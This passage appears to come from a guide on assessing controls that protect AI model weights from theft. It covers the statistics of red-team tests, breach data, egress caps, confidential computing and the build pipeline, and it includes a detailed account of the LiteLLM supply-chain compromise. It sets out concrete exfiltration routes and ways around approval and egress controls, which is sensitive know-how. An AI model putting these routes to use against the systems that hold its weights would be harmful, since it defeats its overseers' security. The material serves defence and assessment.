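Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For smaller samples, the exact formula is better. The 95 per cent confidence level is a convention, and the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* allows for other levels. An assessor who wants 99 per cent confidence can conclude from 20 clean attempts only that the rate is below about 21 per cent.

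If all 20 attempts to get past a control fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the attackers' success rate is about 14 per cent. The true rate may well be 1 per cent, but 20 attempts are too few to show it. If it were 14 per cent, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would have a better than even chance of getting through at least once. Twenty failed attempts are therefore reasonable evidence that a control isn't bad, but poor evidence that it is very good.

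All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by a single team aren't, because the same people bring the same tools and habits to each one. If 30 per cent of capable teams know a trick that always defeats a certain control, and the rest have no way past it, a company that hires one team has a 70 per cent chance of picking one that doesn't know it. That team will fail in all 20 attempts, and the formula will put the bypass rate below 14 per cent, although the rate across capable teams is 30 per cent.

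Counting each red team as one observation is more accurate. One team that fails to defeat the control then rules out almost nothing on its own, and five teams that all fail give an upper bound of 45 per cent on the success rate. Few organisations will pay for many more than five teams. They can learn more from each team by telling the testers exactly how the control works, and by counting distinct methods of attack instead of repeated runs of one method, since twenty versions of the same phishing email are close to a single attempt.

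The result also applies only to attackers like the testers. In RAND's example of the machine-learning stack, an amateur and one of the most capable states had very different chances of success against the same defences. A bypass rate can't be interpreted without knowing the attacker, so the test report should give the operational capacity that the testers imitated, how many days they had, the access they started with, and what they knew about the defences.

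### Isolating one control's effect

When an attempt fails, some other control may have stopped it, or it may have had no chance of succeeding. To find out whether the control being tested stopped the attempt, the testers can build a copy of the system with a decoy in place of the weights, and repeat the attempt there with the control on and off. Switching the control off on the live system would put the real weights at risk of theft.

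If the testers get through in 14 of 20 attempts with the two-person rule off and in none with it on, the rule clearly has an effect. If they get through in none either way, the assessor has learned nothing about the rule, though perhaps something about the testers or the other defences. Small tests can mislead. Two successes in five attempts with the rule off and none in five with it on would be weak evidence that the rule works. If the rule did nothing, and two of the ten attempts were going to succeed anyway, both would fall in the "off" group 22 per cent of the time.

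The order of the attempts matters, because a team that has already got through once knows how to do it again. Testers can run the attempts with the control on and off in random order, or use a separate team for each. A control may also work better in a test copy of the system than in daily use, because the copy tends to be tidier. It has no forgotten accounts and no colleague who approves requests without reading them. Removing one control at a time also doesn't show how several work together along an attack path, which a red-team exercise can test.

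Assessors can use canaries to test theft-detection controls on the live system without endangering the weights. An assessor who moves 20 canaries at unannounced times over several months gets a detection rate, and a detection time for each one the staff notice. Even if the staff notice all 20, the same bound means the miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

A third approach compares incidents before and after an organisation introduces a control. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) did this for a set of organisations, fixing an observation window for each and recording the dates on which controls changed. The organisations had fewer incidents afterwards and handled the remaining ones faster. Four financial firms improved by only 4 to 9 per cent, which the study attributes to the stronger defences they already had. That is plausible, but changes this small could also partly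 reflect ordinary variation between periods.

Before-and-after comparisons tend to overstate a control's effect, because companies often buy security after an unusually bad year and the next year is usually better whatever they buy. Comparing these companies with similar organisations that made no change over the same period helps.

### What breach data show

The largest body of evidence from outside the test environment comes from insurers and brokers, who know which controls firms had and which firms made claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched firms' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the broker divided the incident rate among firms that answered "no" by the rate among firms that answered "yes", and called the ratio *signal strength*. A ratio above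 1 means that firms without the control had a higher rate of incidents.

| Control | Signal strength | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce and restore secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on desktops | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on laptops and servers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
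| Target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The main result, that hardening matters most "by a wide margin", depends on the 4 per cent of firms that didn't have it. In a sample of 1,000 firms, that would be 40. If 2 per cent of the other 960 had an incident, a ratio of 5.58 would mean four or five incidents among the 40, and one incident more or fewer would change the ratio by 1.25. Firms without such a common safeguard are also likely to have weaker security in other ways.

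The patching figures have the same problem. Quick patching of high-severity flaws appears to protect a firm better than quick patching of critical flaws, which is odd because critical flaws are worse. Firms that promise to patch even the lesser flaws within a week are probably careful about everything. Marsh McLennan looked at each control in isolation and warns that the ratios can't be multiplied, because firms adopt controls together. Multiplying the ten strongest ratios would imply that a firm with all ten controls is almost 2,000 times safer than a firm with none.

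Multi-factor login, which experts recommend almost universally, did surprisingly badly. Requiring it for remote access had a ratio of 1.25, but requiring it for administrator accounts had a ratio of 0.85, which means that firms with that requirement had more incidents than firms without it. Firms that required it for both, and for their most sensitive data, had a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that the control works only when firms apply it broadly. That may be true, but confounding could also produce a ratio below 1 for a sound safeguard. Bitsight's *The impact of cyber security management practices* (2023), from a company that sells security ratings, found a strong relationship between good practices and fewer reported incidents, and that larger companies have more incidents. If larger companies are also more likely to require multi-factor login, the control will look worse than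 it is.

The newer data give more detail on coverage. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25 per cent of workstations and laptops with detection software was associated with a further 10 per cent fall in the likelihood of a breach. Login methods that resist phishing were associated with a 9 per cent lower likelihood than methods that don't. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that adoption of the detection software rose from 82 to 91 per cent in two years. Asking whether a firm has the software therefore distinguishes very few firms from the rest, which is a good reason to ask about coverage instead.

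In Marsh's data, firms that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a breach. Rehearsals mostly help after an attacker is inside, so part of the difference probably reflects the kind of firm that holds them. Marsh interprets it as a side benefit of planning, but its data can't distinguish the two explanations.

Academic researchers have tried harder to separate cause from effect. In many datasets, firms with more security have more incidents because they invested after a breach, and Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical relationships between security and harm give spurious results. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, addresses this problem with a survey of Israeli firms and an *instrumental variable*, a factor that pushes firms to take precautions without otherwise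 affecting their risk. The variable is based on questions about a cybersecurity directive. It would not meet that condition if, for example, the directive mostly reached firms that attackers already favoured, and the method would then fail. In the abstract of the working-paper version, Gandal, Moore and colleagues said they knew of no earlier econometric evidence that investment in security makes incidents less likely.

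*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed academic and industry research on which safeguards work. Attack surface management (finding and reducing the systems that outsiders can reach) consistently ranked first, and quick patching ranked second. An assessor can reasonably give both extra weight at the lower security levels.

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examined 45 detailed incidents to identify which controls in a British government-backed scheme would have helped. Patching would have helped in 19 of them, or 42 per cent, while an earlier study had put the figure at 87.5 per cent. The wide gap suggests that estimates of how much a control helps depend heavily on which incidents the researchers choose and how they judge them.

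### Why counting thefts settles little

These studies mostly concern ordinary firms and criminals. Even there, *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) describes the shortage of incident data as a continuing obstacle for insurers and researchers. The shortage is far worse for theft of model weights.

Only a handful of losses are known. Suppose the yearly risk of theft is 2 per cent without a set of controls and 1 per cent with it. A conventional statistical comparison would need about 2,300 organisation-years of data in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Ten companies would take about 230 years to produce enough data for one group.

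Thefts also go unnoticed. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, and the victim's models keep running as before. A thief working for a state has good reason to keep quiet, whereas ransomware criminals reveal themselves to demand payment, and their attacks show up in insurance claims. Victims who discover a theft may not report it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that incident databases are suspect when only a few parts of an organisation report to them, and the same applies to industry-wide data when most companies keep their losses private.

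A clean record is weaker evidence of security when thefts can go unnoticed. Suppose ten companies run for three years without a known theft. By the rule of three, those 30 organisation-years would put the yearly risk below 9.5 per cent if the companies were sure to notice every theft. If they would notice only one in four, the same record is consistent with a yearly risk of up to 38 per cent. So when an organisation tells an assessor that nobody has ever stolen its weights, it is useful to ask how it would know, and then to move a canary to test whether it notices.

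## Where the weights are kept and how they could leave

By the time customers can use a model, copies of its weights have existed on the cluster that trained it, in long-term storage and in the memory of the servers that run it. A control that protects the weights on a disk may not protect them in memory, so an assessor has to check every place the weights are held.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the first draft of NIST's SP 800-239, divides an AI data centre into four zones. In the computing zone, accelerators (specialised chips) train and run the models. The storage zone holds data and models, the access zone connects the data centre to the outside, and administrators run everything from the management zone. Weights normally stay in the computing and storage zones, so a thief working over the network would probably take them out through the access or management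 zone.

The NIST draft lists threats and possible remedies but sets no pass marks. It leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to a related project. The draft is voluntary, though a law firm's commentary on Mondaq points out that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts.

### Counting the copies

Copies of the weights start to accumulate during training. Guo and Tomlinson describe data centres where hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and where one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. The training software therefore saves frequent checkpoints, snapshots of the weights from which it can restart. A checkpoint from the last days of training is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model, but an inventory of "released models" would omit it. Engineers then make backups, fine-tuned versions, smaller versions that run faster, and copies for testing.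 In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, although she expected companies to end the practice.

The checklist item for forgotten copies requires a search that doesn't rely on the organisation's inventory. Searching only for exact duplicates of the official file would miss altered copies, because changing a single number changes a file's digital fingerprint. The assessor should also search by size and format, since few other company files contain hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. Storage bills and logs of large transfers provide a separate record for comparison.

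Comparing two independent searches also gives an estimate of how many copies both missed, by the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose a scan of the storage systems finds 40 copies, the transfer logs list 38, and 30 copies appear in both. The logs then list 75 per cent of the copies the scan found. If they list the same share of all copies, there are about 38 ÷ 0.75 = 51 in total. The two searches together found 48, so they missed about three. The true number is probably higher, because both searches would probably miss a copy on a disconnected laptop.

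An inventory of weight copies is of little use if staff can make new copies anywhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes technical controls that stop weights from being written to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. An assessor can test such a control by asking an engineer with ordinary access to try saving a decoy weight file to a personal storage account, a forgotten project's account and a test machine. The evidence is convincing if every attempt is blocked and there is a reason for every copy added to the inventory since the last assessment.

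### Encryption and confidential computing

Encrypting a weight file makes it useless to anyone without the key, so its protection depends on who can get the key. Cloud storage commonly encrypts files by default and decrypts them for any account that has permission to read them. This protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against someone who steals the login of an engineer with read access. A settings page showing that encryption is on is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe from theft.

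The organisation gets more protection by keeping the keys in a different system from the files, with different administrators. To test this, the assessor gives one tester a storage administrator's rights and another a key administrator's rights, and asks each to produce a readable copy of a decoy file without the other's help. Both should fail, and the key system's log should contain the refused request.

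Encryption in storage stops helping when a server loads the weights, because the accelerator has to calculate with the real numbers. *Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap. It processes data inside a protected area of the hardware, which the machine's own operators and operating system cannot read. The method works in steps:

1. When the server starts, the hardware records which software is running.
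2. It signs that record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The key service compares the record with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the service releases the key to the weights, and decryption happens only inside the protected area.

The assessor can change one approved component on a test server and then request the decoy's key, which the service should refuse to release. A tester with full administrator rights on an unmodified server should also try to read the decoy from memory while it is in use. A third test checks for data left in accelerator memory after the job ends, since Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next customer on shared hardware may be able to read it if the memory is poorly cleared.

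Today's hardware does not protect well enough against the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues point out in the draft SL5 standard of March 2026 that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. A leading state might recruit a technician who can open the machine. They also describe attacks that combine individually approved operations to smuggle data out. The chip's firmware could check the order of operations, or the system could permit only large prepackaged operations already checked for leaks, but it is still unclear whether either would work for everyday training and research. An assessor can reasonably give credit for confidential computing as protection against a prying cloud administrator, but not yet against an OC5 attacker.

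Staff who need only a model's answers can get them through a *hardened interface*, which has no function that returns the weights. The SL5 draft goes further by placing every system that reads the weights in a *Weight Enclave*, an isolated network inside a single building that runs only tested and signed code. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there. To test these controls, someone with an ordinary research account tries to run an unsigned program inside the enclave and to make the interface return anything beyond its intended output. The assessor should also ask for a list of every program that reads the weights directly, because the interface gives little protection if older tools still bypass it.

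### The egress limit

If all this fails and a thief can read the file, a cap on the rate of outgoing data, or *egress limit*, still buys time:

time = size of the file in bits ÷ permitted rate in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The table also gives the times for a thief who first shrinks the file.

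| Permitted rate | 1 terabyte | Shrunk to half | Shrunk to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 23 days |

Neither draft sets a number for the cap. Thiergart and colleagues list the threshold among their open questions, while Guo and Tomlinson say only that some high-security data centres can limit the rate at their gateways. The assessor can work out a maximum from the organisation's own response time. If staff take three days to notice and stop a theft, a thief would just have time to copy a 1-terabyte file at 31 megabits a second, or the same file shrunk to a quarter of its size at 7.7 megabits a second. A cap ten times lower than these rates would limit the loss to about a tenth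 of the file.

Legitimate traffic makes it difficult to set a low cap on outbound data. The SL5 draft assumes that models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and says that an organisation needs other controls where this is not so. The assumption may well be false for a large public service. Suppose the service produces a trillion tokens a day. At about four bytes of text per token, that is 4 terabytes a day, four times the size of a 1-terabyte model. The cap would have to be at least 370 megabits a second, and a thief who could use all of it could copy the whole model in six hours.

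In practice the thief would have to share the line with customers, who would complain if their answers stopped, so the spare capacity matters more than the cap itself. If only 40 megabits a second are spare, the copy takes a little over two days. An assessor should ask for a graph of actual outgoing traffic against the cap, since a high cap with little traffic under it leaves a thief a lot of spare capacity.

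Thiergart and colleagues suggest cutting legitimate traffic by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer. Their design is for a company's internal research network, which has no public services. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an unsolved question whether companies could keep answering queries at SL5. Her team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme. These prototypes could show how low a cap researchers can work with.

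If the cap is only a software setting, an administrator can raise it, and so can anyone who steals that administrator's login. The SL5 draft calls for hardware that physically cannot send data faster than the cap. In either case, the assessor should measure the limit by sending a large harmless file from inside and timing it, then have a tester with administrator rights try to raise the limit unnoticed.

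### Ways round the limit

**Compression.** Guo and Tomlinson describe a shift in AI computing from 32-bit or 64-bit numbers to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit ones. A thief can shrink model weights the same way before copying them out. Rounding 16-bit numbers to 8 bits halves the file. Rounding them to 4 bits, as many people do to run open models on home computers, cuts it to a quarter with some loss of quality. The assessor should therefore base egress calculations on the smallest version still worth stealing. The thief has to run a program on the readable weights to shrink them, so barring unsigned code from the enclave also makes the egress limit more effective.

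A cap on the main gateway doesn't limit data leaving by other routes. Each server typically contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to restart and repair the machine remotely. It connects to the management zone through its own network and works independently of the server's operating system. Guo and Tomlinson list it as a serious threat because of its privileges. An egress assessment needs to check whether that network has its own route out and its own cap.

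Dividing the servers into groups brings a similar problem. If the service with 370 megabits of traffic split it equally among 100 groups, each with a full copy of the weights, a thief who controlled one group would need 25 days to copy them out. A thief who controlled all 100 groups could take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in six hours. The assessor should check that a login for one group does not work on the others, and add up the caps on all the exits that a single stolen login could reach.

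Staff can also be wrong about which exits exist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which its models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. The weights were not at stake, but the same kind of mistake in a weight store would create an uncapped exit. Attackers can reach even a network with no outside connection, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to such networks among the attack vectors. The convincing evidence is a test from inside each zone. Testers try every network connection they can find, including any missing from the official diagram, and record how fast data left.

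Weights can also leave on physical drives, which network caps don't limit. A courier who takes two hours to deliver a 20-terabyte drive moves data at about 22 gigabits a second. The SL5 draft requires encrypted physical media for transfers too big for the enclave's cap, so drives full of weights would routinely leave a secure building. It also forbids direct network links between enclaves, which may make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Weights could also leave on failed disks, which someone has to take away. The assessor can match the serial numbers of removed drives against destruction records, plug an unapproved drive into a server, and have a tester carry a marked dummy drive past the guards.

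**Transfers to partners.** Anthropic offers its main commercial models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Companies that sell models this way generally have to send the weights to machines in their partners' data centres quickly enough to launch on time. That fast route is an obvious target for a thief. The assessor should ask for a record of each transfer and of each time someone raised the transfer cap, including when it was lowered again. A tester can then try to send a decoy file over the approved route to an unapproved destination.

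Once a partner has the weights, their safety also depends on the partner's security. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers, and that Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to withstand corporate spies at those providers.

The first claim is hard to dispute where a provider's staff can reach the running machines. Confidential computing is the main way to weaken it. The claim that Anthropic was falling short is the post's own judgement. An assessor can settle the matter for a given company only by running the same checks at the provider, so a checklist should include whether the contract allows that.

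### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic's February report lists ten controls for weights. They include egress limits, a second employee's approval for access, separate networks for systems of different sensitivity, central monitoring, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even when the login is valid. That last rule makes a stolen login much less useful to an outsider. An assessor can test it by attempting a sensitive operation with a valid test login from an unapproved location.

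The company says only that its egress limits are meant to make large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable". It doesn't publish the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. A cap of 1 gigabit a second would fit the company's description, but would let a thief copy out a 2-terabyte model in a little over four hours.

The February report also says the programme is not designed to stop states with novel attack methods or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so the term includes people with ordinary skills. RAND's SL3 includes defences against insiders, so a company could meet Anthropic's stated aim and still miss part of SL3.

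According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog rud.is, the August report kept the same scope and added that no leading developer meets the higher bar. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify which six. February's list had one visible redaction. The increase may mean that Anthropic knows of more weaknesses or that the private version is franker. An assessor with access to the full text should start with those six controls.

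Anthropic expects theft to become harder to stop because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences. It also argues that closing off other ways to copy a model, such as distillation, makes stealing the weights more attractive. If that is right, an organisation that tightens its API should review its weight security at the same time.

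### Moving a decoy out

A decoy weight file can show how much of a model would be gone before anyone stopped the theft.

The decoy has to be a realistic size to test the egress limit. A 1-megabyte canary can test whether opening a file raises an alarm, but at 100 megabits a second it leaves in less than a tenth of a second. An openly published model about as large as the real one works well, because losing it does no harm and a thief could compress it as they would the real one. Like any canary, it should have the same access rules and monitoring as the real weights, and the security staff should not know it is a decoy.

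Testers should try more than one speed. Alarms often respond to volume, so a transfer at the full permitted rate may set one off while a transfer at a tenth of that rate does not. Here are invented results for a 1-terabyte decoy in an organisation with a 10-megabit cap on its main gateway:

| Route | Rate | Staff stopped it after | Share of the decoy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main gateway, at the cap | 10 megabits a second | 3 hours | 1.4% |
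| Main gateway, slowly | 1 megabit a second | 12 days | 13% |
| Management network, no cap | 1 gigabit a second | Never noticed | All, in 2.2 hours |
| Removable drive | Carried out by hand | Never noticed | All |

The gateway works even against the slow transfer. But a thief could still take the model by either of the other two routes, and lowering the gateway's cap further would not help. The organisation should put a cap and an alarm on the management network, block unapproved drives, and then have the testers repeat all four attempts.

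## The build pipeline

Confidential computing and the two-person rule both let approved software read the weights. The *build pipeline* is the set of systems that turns engineers' code into that software. An attacker who controls the pipeline may be able to get malicious code approved, and that code could then read the weights.

In an AI organisation the pipeline usually has five parts:

- The *code repository* holds every version of the code, and engineers submit their changes to it.
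- *Build machines* fetch each change, assemble the program and test it, usually without anyone starting them by hand.
- *Training jobs* run code from the repository and save checkpoints of the model.
- The *model registry* is a catalogue of models that gives the version, file location and approval status of each.
- The *release system* copies approved programs and models to the servers that customers use.

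Many of these jobs need credentials that give access to the weights. A test job may load a real model to check that new code gives the same answers as old code. A training job has to read its checkpoints after a crash, and the release system copies whole models. Build machines run whatever code engineers submit, so someone who steals one engineer's login can often submit a job that sends out every credential it can access. An attacker did this to the LiteLLM project in October 2026.

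### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source tool for sending requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. On 21 October, as LiteLLM later acknowledged, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version that stole cloud logins and AI service keys from the computers that installed it. Although the attacker wanted credentials and LiteLLM doesn't train leading models, the case is relevant because the project already had many of the controls an assessor would look for. According to *LiteLLM*, a report in the German magazine IT-Administrator, the project had tightened its releases after an earlier attack in March. It released from a private repository, signed its images (packaged copies of the program) and allowed publishing from only one account, which was tied to a laptop in the office.

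Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key went into a public repository by mistake. The key opened an experimental platform on which AI agents proposed code changes. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and recognised that its keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key.

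The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The platform held a login token for an owner of LiteLLM's organisation on GitHub, the service that hosts the project's code. The platform needed only permission to propose code changes, but the token gave the attacker the owner's powers over every repository. GitHub issues such tokens after a two-factor login and doesn't ask for the second factor again, even before sensitive actions.

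The attacker used that token to submit code to internal repositories and make the build machines run jobs that collected secrets. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, reports that these jobs ran 11 days before the malicious release, on the day of the break-in. The jobs gave the attacker two more engineers' tokens and access to other internal systems, where they looked mainly for keys to AI models.

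The attacker then tried to make the release process fetch its code from a lookalike repository, but couldn't get the change approved. So the attacker used the owner's account to switch off the protections and push the change through. A release still needed one account to start it and another to approve it. Until that week, the approval had to come from the special account in the office, but the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could ship urgent fixes. The attacker started the release from one stolen account and approved it from another. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, the attacker used a third account to delete the job records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

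The malicious version stayed on the Python Package Index, the public store for Python software, for an hour and 44 minutes. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

In its first report, on the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw and then found tokens in log files. Two days later, Wang attributed the attack to the unrevoked key instead. The deleted records may have contributed to the early mistake.

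### Credentials that expire

A stored secret works for anyone who holds it until someone revokes it. A pipeline can avoid storing most secrets by having each job prove what it is:

1. When a job starts, the build service issues a signed statement naming the repository, the version of the code and the job.
2. The job presents the statement to the system that it needs, such as the checkpoint store.
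3. The store compares the statement with its access rules.
4. If they match, the store returns a credential that soon expires, often within an hour.

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do later. Help Net Security reports that, after the October release, Wiz saw the attacker start testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after they left the victims' machines. Credentials with a one-hour life would have expired by then. An attacker who expected that could automate the tests and use each credential immediately, so expiry makes stolen credentials harder to use but doesn't prevent their use.

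Expiry also gives little protection when the attacker controls the job. LiteLLM published through Trusted Publishers, a Python Package Index feature that replaces a stored publishing password with an exchange like the one above. With no publishing password to steal, the attacker made the genuine release job publish the malware. Trusted Publishers did not cover the master key and the owner's token, which gave the attacker a way in. An assessor should therefore ask what share of all credentials are short-lived, including those used by experiments and abandoned tools.

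The most useful test of revocation takes little effort. The assessor tries every credential that the organisation recorded as exposed in the past year. At any time between 27 May and 10 October, this test would have shown that LiteLLM's master key still worked, if the staff had recorded it as exposed. After the March attack, LiteLLM had hired a security firm, Veria Labs, to audit its main product, but the key opened a different tool.

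Replacing stolen credentials can also go wrong. Aqua Security, which makes the security scanner Trivy, began replacing its credentials after a theft in late February 2026. According to Trend Micro, it didn't replace them all at once, so the attackers may have seen the new ones. On 19 March, attackers used credentials that still worked to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of one Trivy component to malicious code. The assessor should check that the organisation revokes the old credentials together and doesn't issue new ones on a system that the thief can still read.

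A canary credential is a decoy that grants no access, so an attempt to use it can reveal a theft that staff have missed. The LiteLLM attacker used stolen tokens on several internal systems, so a decoy among the build secrets might well have exposed the attack days before the release.

### Who can change the release process

LiteLLM's release rules worked against ordinary accounts, but an owner could switch them off. An assessor who tested them with an engineer's login in early October would probably have recorded a pass and missed this weakness. The test has to use the most powerful account. LiteLLM had only two owners, according to IT-Administrator, so a short list of owners is not enough if a token belonging to one of them is stored in an experimental tool.

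LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists isolated environments and safer release separation among the improvements to the pipeline after March. But the same owner account controlled both the internal repositories and the release repository, which undid the separation between building and releasing software. Separating them requires different administrators as well as different machines. The same is true of encrypted weights and their keys.

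The attack did not affect LiteLLM's enterprise version, which customers get from a private registry. This is some evidence that a separate registry helps, although the attacker may have chosen the public version because it has more users.

Somebody still has to be able to change the pipeline's rules. An organisation can require a second owner's consent, or a day's delay before any relaxed rule takes effect. The delay gives staff time to notice a change that none of them made, but it also holds up emergency fixes, so staff will be tempted to add an exception. The assessor should ask for a list of all exceptions and when each was last used.

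### Two accounts and one attacker

The October release met the "second approval required" rule because one account started it and another approved it, but a single attacker controlled both accounts and nobody at LiteLLM took part.

Suppose each of two engineers has a 5 per cent chance of having a login token stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both tokens is 0.25 per cent. But if copies of both tokens can be reached from the build machines, a single break-in there exposes both, and the chance of losing both is roughly the chance of that break-in. Requiring a second approval then adds almost no protection against an attacker who breaks into the build machines.

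An approval shows that a person took part if it requires a physical action at that moment, such as touching a hardware security key, and if the build machines can't imitate that action. An attacker then can't use a copied token to give approval. The approver also needs to see the exact source and version of the code. As with two-person approval for the weights, this won't stop an engineer who approves without reading, or one the attacker has tricked or bribed.

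Rules also change between assessments. An assessor in early October would have found LiteLLM's office-only approval rule in force, but it was gone two weeks later. Assessors should ask for a year's history of the rule, with the reason, approver and end date for each relaxation. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but that would have left another conspicuous entry in the audit log. Wang believes the attacker used separate accounts to avoid such entries. Keeping the stricter rule would have given LiteLLM another chance to notice the attack, if anyone was watching the log.

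Tight access can slow the response to an emergency. LiteLLM froze the malicious Python packages at 13:23 UTC, but the container images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to that registry. An organisation can reasonably let one person on call withdraw a release alone, because withdrawing a release is much less dangerous than publishing one.

### Signing and provenance

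To sign a file, a program computes the file's digital fingerprint and uses a secret key to turn it into a code that anyone can check with the matching public key. If a single byte of the file changes, the check fails. A large model consists of many files, so developers usually sign a list of the files' fingerprints. Signing doesn't stop anyone from copying weights, but it helps against theft because the servers that hold the weights can reject any program without an approved signature, including a thief's.

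Servers have to check a file's signature every time they load it, but engineers may be tempted to skip this for models because it can be slow. At 2 gigabytes a second, one processor core would need more than eight minutes to compute the fingerprint of a 1-terabyte model, though many cores can share the work. To test whether a server skips the check, the assessor can alter one byte of a test model after its first successful load and see whether the server loads it again.

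A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key, or the job with the right identity, signed the file. The malicious LiteLLM images had genuine signatures. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and in November moved to *keyless signing*, in which the release job gets a certificate that names it and lasts only minutes. This removes the stored key that a thief could take. The release note of 4 December, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), gives users a command to check that the signature came from the project's release job on the main branch of its release repository. But an attacker who again altered that job on the main branch would pass the check, because the signature would name the same job.

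*Provenance* is a verifiable record of what a program or model was built from, by which system and when. The main standard for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which OpenSSF maintains. It grades builds in levels:

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Catches honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version; anyone can forge the record |
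| 2 | A hosted build service writes and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building | Makes tampering during the build, and forging the record, much harder |

After the March attack, LiteLLM announced that it was adding SLSA provenance so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us". The malicious release in October came from LiteLLM's own pipeline. Even a level 3 build service would have followed the altered build instructions and accurately recorded doing so, because SLSA's build levels don't cover whether anyone reviewed the instructions. The highest level of a later part of SLSA, which covers source code, requires a second trusted person to agree to each change. An organisation that meets this requirement with two accounts rather than two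 people is still open to the same attack.

A provenance record helps only if someone compares it with its expected contents. The build records for the malicious LiteLLM image gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily miss the hyphen, but a program that compared the names exactly would have rejected the image. The assessor should also ask what wrote each line of the record. If the release job wrote the source name, the attacker could have made it write the real one.

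An independent rebuild is harder to evade. The official source code for the malicious version was clean, so rebuilding it on separate machines would have produced a package that differed from the published one. This works only if the same code always produces identical files, which takes effort to arrange. It isn't practical for large models, since nobody repeats a training run costing millions to check the first, and a repeat would rarely produce identical weights. The organisation has to rely on records made during training instead, so the systems that write those records need the strongest protection.

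### Records that builders cannot delete

LiteLLM's staff learned of the malicious release about 80 minutes after publication, which is quick, but 11 days after the attacker's first action. Eleven days is long enough to copy a 1-terabyte model even if transfers are capped at 10 megabits a second.

An organisation can shorten that time by sending a copy of every build record to a separate system as the job runs. Nobody who can run or administer builds, including the owners of the code repository, should be able to alter that copy. Security staff should also get an alarm when someone deletes the original, since engineers rarely have an urgent reason to delete the history of a release. The test should check whether the copy survives and measure how long staff take to ask about a deletion, because records won't shorten detection if nobody reads them.

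### Checking each control

| Control | Weak check | Strong check | Result that shows lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | A policy requires them | Search build machines, settings and logs for stored secrets; plant a test credential with a build job's ordinary rights and try to read a decoy weight file | The credential can't reach the decoy, and its use raises an alarm |
| Separate build and release systems | A diagram shows two systems | Give a tester full control of the build system and ask for a change to a release | Every attempt fails, and staff notice |
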